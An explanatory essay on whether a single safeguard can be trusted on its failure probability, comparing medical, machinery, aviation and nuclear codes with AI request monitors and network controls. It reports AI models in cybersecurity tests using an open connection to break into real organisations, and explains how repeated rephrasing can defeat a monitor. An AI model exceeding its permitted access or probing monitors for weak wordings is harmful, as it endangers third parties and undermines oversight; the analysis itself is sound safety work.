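# Accepting a single safeguard on its stated failure probability in AI safety engineering

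## Single safeguards, backups and the ways they fail

In safety engineering, a hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a live wire, a pressurized tank or an AI model able to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen. A safeguard, or barrier, is whatever stops the hazard from causing that harm. The wire has insulation, the tank has a relief valve, and the model may have a filter on incoming requests. Safeguards sometimes fail, so designers and regulators have to decide for each hazard whether one safeguard is enough or needs a backup. Engineers of reactors, aircraft, machinery and medical equipment have worked on this decision for more than half a century and have written their answers into safety codes. AI developers now face the same decision with less experience and more unusual safeguards.

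### An AI service with two safeguards

Suppose a company sells access to a capable AI model, both as a chatbot and as an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on computers. A user might ask the chatbot for help with a biological weapon, so the company has a monitor, a smaller model that reads each request and blocks the dangerous ones. The agent might reach computers it should not access, so the company has an access control, a network rule that lets the agent connect only to a short list of machines. Each hazard has exactly one safeguard. When, if ever, is that acceptable?

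The AI developer Anthropic uses a close counterpart of this monitor. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes small classifiers that screen for risky biology requests to the company's Claude Fable 5 model. When a classifier fires, the system passes the request to a model with less knowledge of biology. Anthropic accepts that such classifiers miss some harmful content, and that skilled people disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Its other safeguards, listed in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), include training the model to refuse and reviewing past usage for patterns of misuse. The company concedes that none of its safeguards is a perfect defence by itself.

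A safeguard similar to the access control failed when Anthropic was testing its models' hacking skills in environments that an outside partner supplied. The prompt told each model that it had no internet access, and Anthropic believed this too, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left the connection open. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts how models used the connection to break into the systems of three real organisations. A month later, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, where it needed several.

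### The basic vocabulary

A single failure is the loss of one safeguard or component, together with everything that this loss causes. *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, which the US regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission, adopted in 1971, counts several failures as one if they follow from a single occurrence. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying aircraft systems, goes further and counts a set of failures as single unless the designer can show that they are independent. If the monitor and the access control in the example both depend on one administrator's password, a thief who steals it causes a single failure, of the kind engineers call common-cause failure.

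Redundancy means having more than one means of performing the same safety function, and the FAA adds that the means must be independent. The company in the example has two safeguards but no redundancy, because they guard against different hazards, the monitor against dangerous questions and the network rule against stray agents. A second monitor that read the model's answers would add redundancy, provided it did not miss the same cases as the first.

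Some failures are obvious when they happen, as when a blown fuse turns the lights off. A latent failure is one that nobody notices when it happens, and a failure indication is the alarm, signal or test that would have revealed it. Exposure time is the interval between one confirmation that a safeguard works and the next. During that interval, people may be relying on a safeguard that has already failed.

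The open internet connection was a latent failure with a long exposure time. The earliest of the three incidents dates to April 2026, but Anthropic found them only in late July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 past test runs. The two victims it had managed to contact had not noticed either. Checking every route to the internet before the tests, or watching the logs as they ran, would have revealed the connection. SecurityWeek reports that the review did not cover a separate batch of transcripts, in which Anthropic later found a fourth break-in, dating from January.

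### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers state how often a safeguard fails in two different units. One is the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a safeguard does not work when it is needed. If the monitor misses 2 of every 1,000 dangerous requests, its probability of failure on demand is 0.002. The company should then expect one dangerous request to get through in a year with 500 of them, and ten in a year with 5,000. The harm therefore depends on the number of demands as well as on the safeguard. NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and research institute, point out that the tolerable probability of failure on demand shrinks as demands become more frequent.

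A failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of time. Suppose the network rule runs on a device that fails on average once in 100,000 hours, leaving the connection open when it does. Then λ = 0.00001 per hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the expected number of failures in a year is about 0.088, and roughly one such device in twelve will fail within its first year.

For a latent failure, the time between tests connects the two measures. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, define the average probability of failure on demand over a test interval τ as

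PFDavg = (1/τ) ∫₀^τ PFD(t) dt,

where PFD(t) is the probability that the safeguard has already failed by time t after the last test. With a constant failure rate, PFD(t) = 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt while λt is small, and the average comes to about λτ/2. If someone checks the device once a year, its average probability of failure on demand is about 0.044. With a check every month it is about 0.004. The device and its λ are the same in both cases.

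That formula measures whether a safeguard is able to act, not whether it acts correctly. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*, a chapter on the general international standard for electronic safety systems, explains that software that is always running has an average unavailability of zero but may still give the wrong answer on some fraction of demands. The distinction hardly matters for a relief valve, since a valve that has rusted shut is both unable to act and wrong, but it matters a great deal for an AI monitor, which can be online every second of the year and still miss 2 dangerous requests in 1,000. A report of "100% uptime" would not show those misses.

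### Broken parts, wrong designs and attackers

A safeguard can fail because a part of it breaks. IEC 61508 calls this a random hardware failure, one that occurs at a random time through some process of degradation. *Systematic and random error in systems* (Ladkin, 2018) quotes the standard's definitions in full and puts this one more bluntly: "It means that your kit breaks." A probability describes this kind of failure well. Nobody can tell when a given relay will wear out, but a thousand similar relays in similar service fail at a fairly steady rate, so last year's count of failures is a reasonable guide to next year's.

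A systematic failure follows deterministically from a mistake that was in the safeguard's specification, design, software or operating procedures from the start. Repairing the equipment leaves the mistake in place, and only a change to the design or procedure removes it. The open internet connection was a systematic failure, because a new server with the same settings would have been just as open. All software failures are systematic. The definitions that Ladkin quotes include a warning that nobody can accurately quantify the rate of systematic failures, because the events that lead to them are hard to predict.

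*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* argues that probabilities have a place in assessing software, and this seems right as far as it goes. A program that fails on a certain input will fail on it every time, but the inputs may arrive at random, and then the failures do too. Suppose a monitor misreads every request written in some rare dialect. A company can still measure the monitor's miss rate, and the figure will hold as long as that dialect makes up the same share of the traffic. The rate describes the monitor and its stream of requests together, so a change in either one invalidates it.

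An attacker deliberately changes the stream of requests a safeguard receives. Deliberate defeat is the failure of a safeguard because someone looked for its weak point, and a successful attempt on an AI model is usually called a jailbreak. Suppose a monitor fails on one phrasing in 1,000. Someone who sends a single dangerous request, without much thought to its phrasing, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through. Someone who tries 1,000 unrelated phrasings has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of finding at least one that works, unless the company notices the failed attempts and closes the account. Once the attacker finds a phrasing that works, they can reuse it, and the monitor's probability of failure on demand for this user is close to 1 until somebody changes the monitor.

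IEC 61508 would still class a failure caused by an attacker as systematic, because it puts every failure that is not a random hardware failure in that category. The label does not show that, unlike in other systematic failures, an opponent chooses the moment and the input. Other codes leave attackers out of the calculation. The FAA excludes sabotage from the external events that its guidance covers and lists separate documents on security, while the Atomic Energy Commission named industrial sabotage among the matters for which it might still need to develop criteria. A failure probability taken from such a code therefore does not account for attackers.

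Figures measured against real attacks are weak evidence about new attacks, which is a different limitation. In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That result is good evidence about this technique, but whoever invents the next one will choose it because the classifier does not catch it.

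### Two routes to an acceptable design

Safety codes offer two main ways to show that a hazard is under control. A designer can rely on one safeguard if its chance of failing during its service life is negligible, so small that nobody needs to plan for the failure. Otherwise the designer provides more than one safeguard and makes sure that a failed one is detected before the next one fails. Intertek's *Single Fault Condition* (2011) shows that one clause of IEC 60601-1, the main safety standard for electrical medical equipment, includes both options.

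MEDTEQ's *IEC 60601-1 Clause 4.5 Alternate solutions* illustrates "negligible" with a wire that holds up a load. A wire rated for 10 to 30 kg has a measurable chance of breaking. A 200 kg wire is safer than a 50 kg wire, but both are so unlikely to break that the difference doesn't matter in practice.

The second route works because the failure probabilities of independent safeguards multiply. If each of two independent safeguards fails on one demand in 100, both fail together on about one in 10,000. But if one has already failed without anyone noticing, the figure is one in 100 again. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for makers of medical devices, advises designers to assume that an undetected fault will eventually be followed by another, and so to detect the loss of one protective measure before a second is lost. Establishing that two safeguards are independent is also harder than multiplying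 their failure probabilities.

The monitor in the example does not fit either route well. It has no equivalent of the 200 kg wire, since Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any AI model fully proof against jailbreaks. Adding a second monitor helps, but the company must also detect what the first one misses, and in the first monitor's records a dangerous request that slipped through looks just like a harmless one. Under the Johner Institute's strict rule for such cases, designers must treat a fault as part of normal operation if it is likely, if they cannot estimate its probability or if they cannot detect it. The access control is a better candidate for standing alone. It comes close to the strong wire if the machine has no network hardware, but not if it relies on a setting that two firms each believe the other has checked.

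### What a failure probability has to specify

Electropedia, the online dictionary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), defines the measure of *reliability* (2015) as the probability of performing as required, for a time interval, under given conditions. Changing the requirement, the interval or the conditions can greatly change that probability.

The first thing to check about a stated failure probability is the period it covers. A device with λ = 0.00001 per hour is almost certain to survive the next hour. Over a service life of twenty years, at the same constant rate, it has about an 83% chance of failing at least once, and ageing may raise that further. A related entry in Electropedia also allows intervals measured in operating cycles or distance travelled, as long as the unit is stated. "One in 1,000" for a monitor might mean per request, per conversation or per determined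 attacker, and these are very different claims.

The conditions include how people use the item, the stress on it, its surroundings and its maintenance. For a monitor, the equivalents would be the model it watches, the languages and lengths of the conversations, and the kind of people asking. A miss rate measured on short English test questions does not establish the miss rate for longer conversations or other languages.

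The words "as required" are the easiest to overlook, and they mean that someone has to decide what counts as a failure. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the boundary, which cut the number of diverted biology requests by about 85% in its own testing. If an everyday question about a lab result reaches the model, the safeguard has failed under the launch policy but worked as intended under the later one. The Amazon bypass raised the same question with more at stake. The classifiers did not block the requests, so in one sense they failed. Anthropic judged that the requests yielded only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do, and classed the bypass as minor. After learning of the report, the US government placed export controls on the model that stayed in force for more than two weeks.

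## When a code accepts one safeguard as having negligible probability of failure

Clause 4.7 of IEC 60601-1 (IEC, 2005) allows a manufacturer of medical equipment to rely on one safeguard without quantifying its probability of failure. Aviation codes instead assume that a single failure will happen, however improbable it looks.

### Clause 4.7 step by step

The clause requires equipment to be "single fault safe", which means the loss of any one protective measure must not expose anyone to unacceptable risk. A manufacturer can also comply by showing, through its own risk management, that the risk stays acceptable.

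Suppose a 20 kg surgical lamp hangs over an operating table. Its maker could hang it from a single support with a negligible probability of failure. IEC's example is a support with a tensile safety factor of eight, which for this lamp means holding 160 kg before breaking. The maker could instead use a weaker support and add a safety catch. That design complies if someone will notice a broken support during the lamp's service life and before the catch fails too. If nobody would notice, the design complies only if the catch has a negligible probability of failing during the service life.

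Designs with a backup therefore also involve judging a failure to be negligible. In Annex A, which gives the reasons behind the standard's clauses, IEC points out that regular inspection is not enough by itself. The chance of two faults coinciding is negligible only if each fault is itself improbable.

A note to the clause sorts faults by likelihood. Designers may ignore the least likely ones and consider more likely ones one at a time. For faults that count as part of normal operation, such as undetectable ones, they must also consider combinations.

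Manufacturers normally have to simulate, physically or on paper, the failure of any component that could create a hazard. The clause exempts safeguards whose failure is placed in the remote group, which are double insulation, reinforced insulation and what it calls "components with high-integrity characteristics". If one of these is wrongly judged to have a remote chance of failure, no simulation will have shown what happens when it fails.

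IEC does not state how small "negligible" is. Annex A describes single-fault safety as a level of probability that makes a risk acceptable, but gives no figure. IEC did give figures where it had data. For small currents flowing directly into the heart, it extrapolated from published measurements that the commonly used values have a probability of about 0.002 to 0.01 of causing ventricular fibrillation, a deadly heartbeat disturbance. Comparable data did not exist for every bracket and insulator. Annex A also says that for a very severe harm, a manufacturer may conclude that the single-fault approach does not reduce the risk enough.

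Both the clause and its exemption are still in force. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2020), the current edition, keeps clauses 4.7 and 4.9, and an interpretation sheet from March 2021 still leaves out the safeguards in 4.7 a) when explaining which component failures a manufacturer must anticipate. The sheet also instructs inspectors to examine the contents of the risk management file, not just confirm that it exists. *The IEC 60601 Family of Standards* (In Compliance Magazine) gives late 2028 as the expected date for the first nearly complete draft of the fourth edition, with guidance on AI in the part that covers software.

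### Margins, tests and high-integrity components

Reinforced insulation is a single insulation system that gives the protection of two separate layers. In equipment that runs on 220 to 240 V mains, reinforced insulation that protects a patient must withstand a test at 4,000 V, about 17 times the working voltage. One ordinary layer must withstand only 1,500 V. Before the test, the equipment spends 48 hours in a cabinet at about 93% humidity. IEC based the test voltage mainly on the brief surges in mains supplies, which go far above the normal voltage, so the margin is smaller than the factor of 17 suggests.

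Passing a strength test is still not enough, because the test shows only that one sample is strong today, and clause 4.7 depends on thousands of units staying strong for years. An earlier edition set no minimum thickness for most insulation, as long as it passed. IEC came to think that a very thin film might pass and yet not insulate reliably in every unit throughout its service life, so the 2005 edition added a thickness requirement for voltages above 71 V, with separate conditions for thin sheets.

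Clause 4.9 deals with the same problem for components in general. If a fault in a component could create an unacceptable risk, the manufacturer must use a component with high-integrity characteristics, and must choose and evaluate it for its conditions of use, service life and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The manufacturer first works out which characteristics safety depends on, then looks for a component that has them. For a support cable, those might be breaking strength and resistance to bending.

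Annex A describes tests on a representative sample as only part of the evidence. It also lists surveillance during manufacture and after assembly, tests on each production lot, control of manufacturing defects, maintenance, how the component can fail, its surroundings and its interaction with other equipment. The list is demanding, but IEC asks for the items only "as appropriate", and the compliance check is an inspection of the manufacturer's file and selection criteria.

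Clauses 4.7 and 4.9 are slightly circular when read together. Clause 4.9 calls for a high-integrity component wherever a failure would be unacceptable, and clause 4.7 gives such a component as an example of one with a negligible probability of failure. A manufacturer in a hurry could call a component high-integrity just because the design needs one, so the label is only meaningful if the file contains the evidence from the list.

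The manufacturer also decides how long the claim has to hold by setting the expected service life, in years or number of uses. IEC treats that decision as a precondition for applying clause 4.7. The claim is easier to justify over five years than over fifteen, but a manufacturer that states five should also give hospitals a way to tell when the equipment is nearing the end of its life.

A manufacturer can sometimes avoid the question of probability by making the failure harmless. An interpretation sheet from 2009, which IEC reprints with the current edition, explains an exemption from fire testing for circuits that cannot dissipate 15 W, or release 900 J, when they fail. Such a circuit may fail often, but it does not have enough energy to start a fire. Under the same sheet, common electronic parts with a history of use without causing fires do not count as likely sources of ignition, though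 this argument from experience is weaker.

### A failure rate worked through

IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2013), another interpretation sheet, gives a rare numerical example for equipment whose outer surface becomes too hot to touch safely after a fault. IEC allows temperatures of up to 105 °C on surfaces that only the operator can reach, if the instructions carry a warning and a risk assessment supports the decision.

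In the example, the parts whose failure could overheat the surface have a combined failure rate of 60 FIT. One FIT, short for "failure in time", is one failure per billion hours, so

λ = 60 × 10⁻⁹ = 6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

A failing device would smell and stop working properly, and the assessor estimates that in one case out of three the operator would nevertheless not switch it off at once and would suffer a burn. The rate of burns is then

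(1/3) × 6 × 10⁻⁸ = 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour.

Over the 8,760 hours in a year, this comes to 0.000175, which the sheet rounds to 0.0002. The fictional company tolerates harm of this severity at up to 0.0003 per year, so it accepts the risk. With 10,000 of these devices in continuous use, it should expect slightly fewer than two burns a year.

The inputs differ a lot in quality. The 60 FIT figure comes from MIL-HDBK-217F, a US military handbook for predicting the failure rates of electronic parts, and it covers random hardware failures, not design mistakes. The one-in-three figure is an estimate of human behaviour with no stated source. If operators failed to react in 58% of cases instead of 33%, the annual figure would exceed 0.0003 and the company would have to reject the same device.

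The limit of 0.0003 is also the company's own. The sheet applies clause 4.5, which permits alternatives to the standard's usual requirements, and not the "negligible" test in clause 4.7. MEDTEQ argues that clause 4.5 is not meant for alternatives that are riskier than the standard's solution, even if the manufacturer's own scheme accepts them. The sheet similarly requires the remaining risk to be comparable to that of a device that meets the usual temperature limits. But the worked example stops once the result is under the company's limit and never makes this comparison, so it is a good model of the arithmetic but leaves out part of the argument.

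### Fault exclusion in machinery

ISO 13849 is the main standard for the parts of machine controls that keep people safe, such as the circuit that stops a press when someone opens its guard. Its counterpart to a negligible probability of failure is fault exclusion, a documented decision to leave a particular fault out of the safety analysis. Dold's *Fault exclusion*, a manufacturer's glossary entry, describes it as a compromise between the safety requirements and the theoretical possibility of a fault. Control Engineering's *Machine Safety* reproduces a clause that allows an exclusion if the fault is improbable, if good engineering practice prevents it, or if the technical requirements for the specific hazard justify it. The clause also gives an economic reason for exclusions, which is that some of these faults would cost too much to detect during operation.

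A designer excludes specific faults rather than whole parts. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), the draft of a new Part 2 of the standard, shows the difference in its tables. A designer may exclude a short circuit between two wires if they are permanently fixed and protected against external damage, but may never exclude a break in one of them. For certain types of resistor, the designer may exclude a short circuit but not an open circuit. The designer can therefore rely on these exclusions for a circuit that becomes dangerous when current flows by mistake, but not for one that becomes dangerous when current stops.

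For mechanical parts, the draft permits designers to exclude fracture, wear, loosening, deformation and sticking. The conditions vary slightly by fault but include careful choice of material, sound manufacture and, for most faults, generous dimensions and lubrication. The exclusions hold only for the specified lifetime. One of the approved springs is designed to stay safe even if it breaks. The gaps between its coils are narrower than the wire, and it must keep enough force after a fracture.

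The draft also suggests margins for electrical parts. Switched contacts should carry less than half their rated current, and the expected number of switching operations should be at most 10% of the device's electrical durability. Other conditions have no numerical limits. They use words such as "robust" and "sufficient", which the draft leaves to more specific product standards to define, so two competent designers could disagree about whether a part qualifies.

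Designers must justify and document every exclusion and any departure from the lists. An exclusion in an electrical system is valid only while the parts operate within their ratings, and even that may not be enough. The draft warns about "tin whiskers", needles of metal up to several hundred micrometres long that can grow from tin plating in lead-free products and cause short circuits. If the risk of whiskers is high, ISO considers it useless to exclude a short circuit across a resistor, because a whisker can connect the contacts of even a sound resistor from the outside. If the designer recorded why the fault was excluded, a later engineer can see that a change of plating has undermined the reasoning.

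The strictest limits apply at performance level e, the highest of ISO 13849's five grades for how dependably a control system performs its safety function. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, reports that a subsystem may not reach this level on fault exclusions alone. The draft of Part 2 requires redundancy at level e for most position switches and push-buttons. It exempts the mechanical side of emergency stop devices if the designer accounts for a maximum number of operations.

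The draft allows no exclusions for integrated circuits at any level. For programmable or complex chips, its entry is "None" both for faults in all or part of the function, "including software faults", and for hardware faults that go unnoticed because the chip is so complicated. The drafters acknowledge that the boundary between simple and complex chips, at 1,000 gates or 24 pins, is arbitrary, but it makes little difference here because neither kind qualifies for an exclusion.

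The 2023 edition of Part 1 mostly tightened and clarified existing practice. "Fault exclusion" became a defined term, as a clause-by-clause comparison by IBF shows. The edition also includes the restriction at level e, which had previously appeared only in a separate technical report. A comment that complex components are unsuitable as "well-tried" components became a requirement. The edition also relaxes one requirement. The most fault-tolerant type of design must survive an accumulation of undetected failures, but DGUV explains that nobody can prove that every conceivable failure is detectable. Designers may now leave out undetected failures that are theoretically conceivable but irrelevant in practice, if they document and verify the decision.

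The draft of Part 2 continues in this direction, though it may change before publication. A new clause explains how exclusions fit into the design process, and the procedures for validating a finished system have moved to Part 1. A new table allows no exclusions for errors in digital communication, such as lost, delayed or disguised messages. A new annex covers soft errors, which are bit flips in a chip's memory that don't damage the chip and are caused mainly by radiation. Designers have to reduce, detect or estimate these errors.

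These standards mostly do not cover deliberate attacks. DGUV notes that the 2023 edition does not cover IT security and has no specific requirements for software that uses AI. The EU's machinery regulation requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties, but the draft of Part 2 lists this among the provisions it does not cover. IEC's *Medical electrical equipment* (2025), a technical report with examples of how equipment can keep performing after a single fault, also leaves security breaches for manufacturers to consider elsewhere.

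### What the accepted cases have in common

Neither standard offers a general theory of when one safeguard may stand alone, but the cases they accept share five conditions:

- The physics of failure is known. Engineers understand why steel breaks and why insulation conducts, and can calculate or measure when it will happen.
- There are few failure modes, so a designer can list them and deal with each. Where complexity makes such a list impossible, as in an integrated circuit, the machinery standard allows no exclusion.
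- The margin is generous, as with a support that can hold eight times its load.
- The environment has bounds. The medical standard's insulation distances assume a certain severity of surges on the mains, and IEC warns that they are inadequate where the surges are worse.
- Someone has stated a service life, and the claim covers that period only.

The conditions depend on one another, so a very good result on one does not make up for missing another. A margin protects only against failure modes that the designer has thought of, and a cable eight times as strong as necessary does not help if an installer forgets the bolt that holds it. A designer also needs to know how large the load might become to decide how strong the support should be.

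### A steel support and a software filter

A thick steel support that would break at 800 kg holds a 100 kg X-ray unit above a patient, giving a safety factor of eight. If a 100 kg technician hangs from the unit, the load doubles and the safety factor falls to four. If corrosion has also removed half of the steel's cross-section, the factor falls to two, and the support still holds. The designer can calculate this without having seen that particular accident, because strength varies smoothly with load and thickness, and a support that holds one load will also hold a lighter one.

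The claim about the support still has to cover its bolts, its welds and the ceiling, which carry the same load. The claim is limited to a stated life because repeated movement can weaken steel over the years. Once those points are settled, the support meets all five conditions, and it is reasonable not to plan for its failure.

Exhaustive testing can bring a simple software filter closer to meeting this standard. Suppose a filter in an infusion pump rejects any dose setting above a limit, and the setting is a whole number from 0 to 255. A tester can check that the program handles all 256 values correctly, but this test does not show that the chip will keep running the program correctly. The machinery draft would allow no exclusion for the chip, and the 2021 medical interpretation sheet lists programmable subsystems and monitoring units among the parts whose failure manufacturers should anticipate.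 The pump would need a second means of protection, or very good evidence about the hardware.

An AI monitor that reads requests in ordinary language is much further from being accepted on this basis. A message of 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10⁸⁰ forms, most of them nonsense, so a tester can only sample them. Sampling is less of a problem for steel, which behaves predictably between the tested points, than for a monitor, which may block a request in one wording and pass the same request in another. Nobody has a theory that predicts which wordings will get through, or a complete list of the ways the monitor can fail.

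The company could try to build in a margin by setting the monitor to block anything even slightly suspicious. Suppose the monitor gives typical dangerous requests a suspicion score of 0.9 and blocks everything above 0.1. This ninefold margin in the score offers little protection if a small change of wording can move a dangerous request from 0.9 to 0.05. It would resemble the steel's margin only if the company could show how far rewording can move the score.

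A service life is the easiest of the five conditions to specify, since the company can limit its claim to one version of the monitor guarding one version of the model. Bounding the environment is harder, because anyone with an account can type anything. A saboteur would have to enter the hospital to cut through the steel support, and would bring down only one X-ray unit. Someone who finds a wording that defeats the monitor can use it from anywhere and share it with every other customer. A company that followed either standard would therefore have to plan for the monitor to fail, however well it scored in testing.

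## Codes that assume a single failure whatever its probability

Medical and machinery codes let a designer argue that a particular safeguard will not fail. For the worst accidents, the codes for large aircraft and nuclear reactors instead require the designer to assume that any one part fails, however reliable it is, and to show that the rest of the design can handle the failure. The aircraft and reactor codes still let designers exclude some failures, but on different grounds from each other.

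### The rule for large aircraft

Section 25.1309 of the US aviation regulations covers the systems of large aircraft. Its current text comes from the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which took effect that September. A catastrophic failure condition, meaning one that would kill two or more people and usually destroy the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable" and must also not result from a single failure. Manufacturers already worked this way, but the revision made the ban on single failures explicit.

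The FAA's guidance on the rule explains "extremely improbable" as not expected to happen in the whole operating life of all aircraft of one type. For calculations, this means a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years would fly 90 million hours, so a failure condition with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour would have about a 9% chance of ever occurring in that fleet.

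Suppose one valve could bring down the aircraft if it failed, and its maker can show a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. That rate is ten times lower than the numerical limit, but the design still fails to comply. The maker has to add a backup or change the design so that the aircraft survives if the valve fails.

The ban covers only catastrophic outcomes. For less severe ones, the rule limits the probability but does not forbid a single failure as the cause:

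| Severity | Typical worst effect | Highest probability per flight hour | May a single failure cause it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Distress, possibly injuries | About 10⁻⁵ | Yes, if rare enough |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 10⁻⁷ | Yes, if rare enough |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 10⁻⁹ | No |

Aviation therefore does accept single safeguards on their stated failure probability, but not where a failure could destroy the aircraft.

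### Where one in a billion came from

The figure of 10⁻⁹ goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s, and the FAA recounts how British regulators arrived at it. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours, and estimated that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that there were no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

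10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

The number 100 was a working assumption. An aircraft with 1,000 such conditions, each exactly at the limit, would suffer a catastrophe caused by its systems once per million hours. That was the rate of severe accidents from all causes when the regulators began.

The British regulators did not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however improbable the failure, and they never applied the figure to single failures. Someone who defends a lone safeguard by saying it meets "the aviation standard of 10⁻⁹" is therefore using only half of the standard. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under them have been acceptably safe in service. But those aircraft also had to survive any single failure, so their record does not show how safe aircraft designed to the number alone would have been.

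### Failures that any expert would rule out

As a narrow exception, paragraph 7.3.2 of the FAA's guidance lets an applicant leave out a failure if "any knowledgeable, experienced person would unequivocally conclude" that it would not occur. The exception also covers a failure that could happen only alongside a wholly unrelated one that would itself be catastrophic. For example, a latch might be able to break only after the wing had come off. The applicant may not use probabilistic methods to decide whether a failure qualifies.

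A judgement that a part will not fail is still a judgement about probability, but the FAA does not accept a calculated failure rate as evidence for it. Such a rate covers only the ways of failing that the analyst included, and the exception depends on whether anything else could go wrong. The test is strict, because one competent engineer with a plausible way for the part to fail is enough to defeat the claim. Its weakness is that it relies on finding that engineer. If everyone consulted was trained in the same tradition, they may all overlook the same thing.

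Under the related paragraph 3.2.4.1.2, the FAA does not consider a catastrophe caused by a single failure to be extremely improbable, with two exceptions. One is a theoretical failure so physically implausible that the FAA can agree it will never occur. The other is a failure that is catastrophic only under operating or environmental conditions that are extremely remote (about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour or less). This probability applies to the conditions, not to the reliability of the part.

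Some structural parts of aircraft systems must also satisfy separate rules on fatigue and damage. For most of these parts, the FAA does not accept compliance with those rules as proof that a single failure will not occur, because the part could break for a different reason.

The guidance is more lenient towards some safeguards needed only in a rare emergency. For example, fire protection in a cargo hold may lack redundancy if any single failure that disables it meets the criteria for a "major" condition, about 10⁻⁵ per hour. The aircraft is in danger only if a fire breaks out while the protection has failed. When an applicant combines two probabilities like this, the FAA expects the events to be independent or the analysis to account for their dependence.

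Like a fire extinguisher's failure, an AI monitor's failure matters only when the safeguard is needed, in this case when somebody makes a dangerous request. But multiplying the probability of such a request by the probability that the monitor fails would understate the risk, because an attacker can choose a moment when the monitor has failed, whereas the timing of a fire doesn't depend on whether the extinguisher works.

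### Exemptions and thrust reversers

Section 25.1309 leaves certain failures to other rules, including engine rotor bursts, jammed flight controls and some single failures in the brakes. The FAA considers it impractical to calculate probabilities for jams, so a different section requires the aircraft to survive a jam at any position the controls normally reach. For brakes, a separate rule allows a single failure to at most double the stopping distance.

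The engine maker Pratt & Whitney asked for a wider exemption during the 2024 revision. Engine regulations already make an exception for certain single elements, and the company wanted the aircraft rule to include it. The FAA refused because the engine regulations do not cover how an engine's failure affects the aircraft, so an exception that is sound for the engine may not be sound for the aircraft.

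Thrust reversers were also disputed. They direct engine thrust forwards to slow an aircraft after landing, and can be catastrophic if they deploy in flight. The older rule required the aircraft to remain controllable if this happened. The revision added what the FAA calls a "reliability option", which lets the manufacturer assume that deployment would destroy the aircraft and show that the reverser system complies with section 25.1309. High reliability alone does not satisfy this option, because the ban on single failures still applies.

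A consulting firm objected to the option and cited three incidents from the previous twelve months. The FAA replied that none was a thrust reverser deployment. In each case, either the warning was false or a primary lock had failed and the secondary lock had stopped the reverser door after a small movement. These incidents support the FAA's confidence in the designs, but they also support having the second lock. The FAA reports one in-flight deployment, on a FedEx MD-11 in June 2023. The aircraft's manufacturer had shown that it was controllable in some flight conditions and had relied on a reliability analysis for the rest.

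### The nuclear criterion and passive components

The nuclear single-failure criterion requires a safety system to work despite any one failure within it. Engineers assume this failure in addition to an accident that has already begun. If a pipe breaks and one pump is enough to cool the core, the plant needs at least two pumps, because one of them might not start. The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association asks engineers to assume the worst single failure at the most unfavourable time.

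The criterion distinguishes active components, such as pumps and most valves, from passive ones, such as pipes and tanks, which work without moving or changing state. *Assessing Regulatory Requirements and Guidelines for the Single Failure Criterion* (Basic and Vrbanic, 2015), a review for Canada's nuclear regulator, compares how codes treat the two. The US definition in Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50 covers both, but under a footnote, designers should assume passive failures in electrical systems, while the conditions for assuming them in fluid systems are "under development". The review still quotes that footnote, more than four decades after the Atomic Energy Commission adopted the criteria. An industry standard, ANSI/ANS's *Single failure criteria for light water reactor safety-related fluid systems* (1981), interprets the requirement for designers but excludes structural supports and common-mode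 failures.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a more definite exemption. Requirement 25 of its design standard, SSR-2/1, requires designers to take account of a passive component's failure unless their analysis justifies a high level of confidence that the component is very unlikely to fail, and that its function would survive the accident in which it is needed. A pipe that is extremely reliable in ordinary service, for example, could fail the second condition because it might break in the earthquake that makes it necessary.

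Basic and Vrbanic report that, under the shared requirements of Europe's electricity producers for new reactors, a passive component may qualify for exemption from the assumed failure if its design, manufacture, installation, inspection and maintenance are all of high quality. The justification must cover the whole period for which the plant needs the component after an accident. For the first 24 hours, the requirements treat a leak in a fluid system as not credible. A check valve is a borderline case because it has a flap that the flow itself pushes open or shut. Designers should assume that the valve fails if it has to change position, unless they have enough evidence that this is unduly pessimistic.

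The nuclear exemption is wider than the aviation one because "very unlikely" leaves room for a probability estimate, but narrower because it applies only to passive components. An AI monitor would not qualify because it has to make a decision about each request, which makes it more like a pump than a pipe. The absence of a network connection would be closer to a passive safeguard.

### The reactor pressure vessel

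The hardest case for the criterion is the reactor pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the core and its cooling water at high pressure. If it burst, water could escape faster than the emergency pumps could replace it, and fragments might damage the containment building. A plant cannot keep a second vessel ready to take over, as it can with a pump, so regulators must either prohibit this kind of reactor or accept that a single component will not fail.

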